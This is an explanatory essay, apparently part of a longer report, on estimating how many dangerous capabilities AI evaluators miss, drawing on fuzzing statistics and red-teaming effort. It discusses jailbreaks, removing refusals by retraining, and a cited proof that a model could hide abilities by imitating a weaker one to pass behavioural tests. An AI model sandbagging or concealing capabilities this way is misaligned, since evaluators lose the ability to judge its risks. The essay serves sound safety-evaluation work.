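If the evaluators had spent no time on type B, the weight would be 0.8 divided by zero, which is undefined. Evaluators who spent half a week on type B and found nothing could say with 95% confidence that the second group would start at no more than about 4.8 type B finds a week, but evaluators who never looked could give no limit. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on judging one decision rule from records made under another, explains that such records contain no information about outcomes in regions they do not cover, so the resulting bias may be impossible to remove. Statisticians often drop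 those regions from the analysis, which changes the question. An evaluator who wants to know about attackers' unusual methods would be dropping the cases they need to study.

The condition that effort must be equally productive fails in several of the cases, including the biology trials and the Chalmers experiment. The types of effort can also be too broad. Two teams could each log a week of "prompting" and do very different work. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

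### What fuzzing shows about the next discovery

Software testers can estimate the chance of a new discovery without fitting a curve. The method comes from work on fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on them. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a security company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company told him that its researchers mostly decided from experience when to stop.

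Böhme borrowed a solution from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet seen. Each behaviour of the program counts as a species, and each input as an animal that the fuzzer has caught. The estimate of the chance that the next input will show something new is

f₁/n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared only once, the chance is about 20 in a million. To see why, pick any input and imagine that it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour, and that is true of 20 of them. According to *STADS* (2018), Böhme's fuller account of the method, Alan Turing developed the estimator with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes. An error would be one kind of new behaviour, so if no error has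 appeared, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal one.

The invented evaluators could use the same method if they noted every time they came across a technique again. After ten weeks they would expect to have found about 5.1 type A techniques and 6.5 type B techniques exactly once. Dividing the total by ten weeks gives 1.2 new techniques a week, which is their true rate, and they do not have to assume that all techniques are equally easy to find. Dividing by the effort on each type instead gives 0.54 per week of effort on type A and 13.1 on type B. Weighted for the second group, that comes to

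0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 13.1 = 10.6

which is the true rate. It beats the estimate of 11.6 because techniques found only once reflect how many are still left. The uncertainty, at about 39%, is no smaller. Ecologists also have a formula for the total number of species, which uses the number seen exactly twice. The evaluators would expect to have found fewer than one type B technique exactly twice, so the formula would not help them.

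According to Böhme, the estimate gives the risk that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, will find something the tester missed. It does not include faults that the fuzzer cannot trigger, such as a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low, if the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery. In 2018, Böhme suggested combining estimates from fuzzers that search different parts of the input space, but he described this as future work.

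### Adaptive bias

The estimate also assumes that the chances stay the same throughout the campaign, but the most widely used fuzzers change them by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and modifies it slightly to make further inputs, so each discovery makes related discoveries more likely. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. If an engineer stops when the estimate falls below the permitted level, the campaign might have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

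People who elicit capabilities adapt in much the same way. They build on whatever worked last, and one good scaffold can make several other improvements possible. Suppose that each type B technique the second group finds adds 5% to the original chance of finding each of the others. After a week, the group would still be finding 10.8 type B techniques a week, compared with 7.6 under the simple model. An estimate that was right at the start would soon be too low. Anderson described an extreme case of this effect, in which the first successful attack on banks' PIN processors was followed by a rush of others.

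Researchers have since found ways to reduce the bias. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues take a short stretch of a campaign, over which the chances change little, shuffle its inputs so that their order no longer matters, and apply the standard estimator. They repeat this for many stretches and extend the trend, which is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. On four of five programs, their prediction error was at least ten times smaller than with the existing method. The technique needs a lot of data, though. A fuzzer can run thousands of inputs a second, while a team eliciting an AI model may have a few dozen successes in total.

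The standard estimate can also be too high, because one input can reveal many linked behaviours at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program and adds about a thousand pieces of code that no other input has reached. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10 new pieces of code per input. Only three of the hundred inputs had reached anything unique, so counting those inputs instead gives 0.03. On real programs, the standard estimator would have led a tester to waste seven times as much time before stopping. Evaluators could make the same mistake if they counted ten small improvements from one new scaffold as ten separate discoveries.

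### Evaluators' advantages and outsiders' numbers

Differences in access can favour evaluators. A developer can test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, retrain it before anyone else has the weights, and use training methods that few others know. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests for misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, which may mean keeping some models and tools from attackers. Evaluators lose most of this advantage if the weights are stolen or published, so a test result that relies on exclusive access also relies on the company's security.

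*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that government institutes and other outside evaluators mostly tested models through the ordinary interface with safeguards on. AISI has since tested some models with safeguards off. Results without safeguards apply to anyone who can get round them, for instance by retraining an open-weight model or finding a jailbreak, while results with safeguards apply to people who use the public version and cannot get past its protections. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report both, and they warn that even tests with safeguards on give only a lower bound on harm, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

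Outsiders have numbers and time. Anderson's K/t rule for software flaws gives a rough idea of how large the evaluators' advantage must be to make up for that. Suppose that the evaluators put in t weeks of work, and that their access makes each week worth λ weeks of an outsider's. If outsiders then put in T weeks, they find

K · ln(1 + T/(λt))

techniques that the evaluators missed. With 170 weeks of work by evaluators and 3,000 by hobbyists, the hobbyists find 2.9K techniques if the evaluators have no advantage (λ = 1) and 1.5K if the advantage is five. For comparison, the evaluators found about 0.7K in the second half of their own work. Their access would have to make them about 18 times as productive to hold the hobbyists to that number.

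The formula assumes that both groups use the same mix of techniques, and that hobbyists neither duplicate nor share their work. An advantage may also help with only some abilities. For example, removing refusals helped gpt-oss in biology but not in hacking.

Some observers doubt that outsiders can improve a released model much by tinkering with it. They argue that developers now use enough reinforcement learning to draw out most of what a model can easily do before release, and that months of work on a scaffold may add less than waiting six months for the next model. For tasks whose results are hard to check, they suggest a rough bound based on assuming that a model could do as well as it does on the checkable tasks it trained on.

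The cases support this view in part. On The Last Ones, newer models improved results far more than a tenfold increase in tokens did. On InterCode CTF, however, a better setup helped far more than a newer model. Both findings were true at the time, but the choice of model may well matter more now because newer models need less help. The comparison still doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release, because attackers can use a better scaffold with today's models and with the next one.

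### Whether tests can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model. Further training or a new scaffold may always reveal more. Their main example is the Meta hacking test on which Project Zero's scaffold raised a score from 5% to 100%. The model reached 71% in a single attempt, so most of the gain came from the scaffold rather than from repeated tries. They add that a model can learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might manage the whole task with a little help.

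Mahran (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Evaluators can judge only the differences they can detect. If an evaluator cannot tell a correct laboratory procedure from one with a subtle mistake, a model that knows the difference can answer exactly like a model that does not. Mahran proves that a model able to make at least every distinction its evaluator can make can always pass for the evaluator's equal, and that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. More elicitation does not help, although an evaluator who can detect finer differences may. A safety argument based only on behaviour therefore has to assume that the model is not hiding anything.

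The proof shows that such concealment is possible, not that current models do it. It assumes that a model can produce any pattern of answers its perceptions permit, even one it could not work out in practice. Mahran also cites published findings in which adding noise to a model's parameters exposed deliberate underperformance, so imperfect concealment can fail.

These arguments rule out an absolute upper bound, but not a bound for a particular group over a particular period. Under Böhme's assumptions, f₁/n is an upper bound on the chance that a tester with the same profile will find an error next. Barnett and Thiergart accept something similar for misuse, where only abilities that people can draw out of a model matter. They say evaluators who consistently outperformed attackers could assess misuse risk, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or draw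 out too little of a model's ability.

Their objection is hardest to answer for a model that acts on its own. It might use abilities that no human tester has discovered, and evaluators have no outside group whose budget, skill and deadline they could try to match.

### Practical responses

Evaluators can reduce the problem cheaply by spreading their effort. The gain is largest when they have neglected something almost completely. In the invented example, ten weeks of work gives these results:

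| Evaluators' split between types A and B | Type A found | Type B found | Second group's rate of finding what they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 10.6 a week |
| 80/20 | 57.6 | 22.0 | 5.9 a week |
| 60/40 | 54.6 | 31.9 | 3.0 a week |
| 50/50 | 51.9 | 34.6 | 2.4 a week |

If the evaluators move from a 95/5 split to 80/20, they find about one fewer type A technique and almost 15 more of type B. The extra finds cut the uncertainty of a reweighted estimate from 37% to about 21%. The 60/40 split is Bishop's fair profile, which evaluators could not identify in advance.

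Cao and colleagues measure how spreading effort affects reliability in a small software example. The testers know only that users will spend between 48% and 62% of their time in one of two modules, and the true figure is 50%. Testers who plan for 62% lose 3.4% of the reliability they could have achieved, while those who plan robustly, for the worst case in the range, lose 0.8%. A good guess does better still, as planning for 54% loses only 0.4%. Robust planning is therefore worthwhile when testers have little idea of the true profile, as is usually the case for evaluators of a new model. However, the testers in this example and the evaluators in the table know what the categories are, and nobody can spread effort onto a type of technique they haven't thought of.

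Evaluators could publish a separate estimate for each kind of actor. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting curves across token budgets, which account for differences in the amount of effort but not in the mix of techniques. They warn that a plateau on such a curve may come from a turn limit or a timeout, and their own curves are lower bounds because they deliberately kept their methods simple. A fuller report would give the effort and discoveries for each type of technique, so that readers could apply their own weights.

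If evaluators are unsure of an attacker's profile, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible ones. For example, if the second group might spend 50% to 90% of its effort on type B, the estimate ranges from 6.8 to 11.8 finds a week. Publishing this range would be more honest than giving one figure for a group nobody has observed. But it might also help attackers choose where to work, so companies may prefer to share the details only with regulators.

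A safety margin is harder to justify with numbers. Barnett and Thiergart observe that protective measures must go beyond what the tests have shown, but nobody can be certain how far. Past mismatches vary too much to give a single figure. A larger token budget made AISI's time horizon for the best models seven times as long but hardly changed scores on SWE-Bench Pro. A margin large enough for the first would make nearly every model look dangerous on the second. Each ability therefore needs its own margin, which should be wider where evaluators have tried few types of technique. In the invented example, a cautious company could plan for 23 discoveries a week, the top of the 95% interval, instead of the central 11.6.

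Böhme proposes checking whether an estimate is reliable by comparing predictions with results while the campaign is still running. Evaluators could predict how many new techniques a second team with a different mix of skills would find in a week, then have that team do the work. A result well above the prediction would suggest that the teams differ in skill, that discoveries are building on one another, or that the second team has tried something the log does not cover. This check would cost much less than repeating the whole evaluation, but it would still test only the kinds of people the company could recruit.

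No estimate stays valid indefinitely. Zhao recommends that every reliability claim name the system version, the conditions of use and the changes that should trigger a new assessment, with light monitoring between full rounds of testing. For a model's dangerous abilities, the triggers could include a widely shared new scaffold, a large fall in computing prices, and any leak of the weights, since a leak ends the evaluators' advantage. A developer can do little about a worse result from a later assessment once it has published the weights, so it needs a wider safety margin before release.
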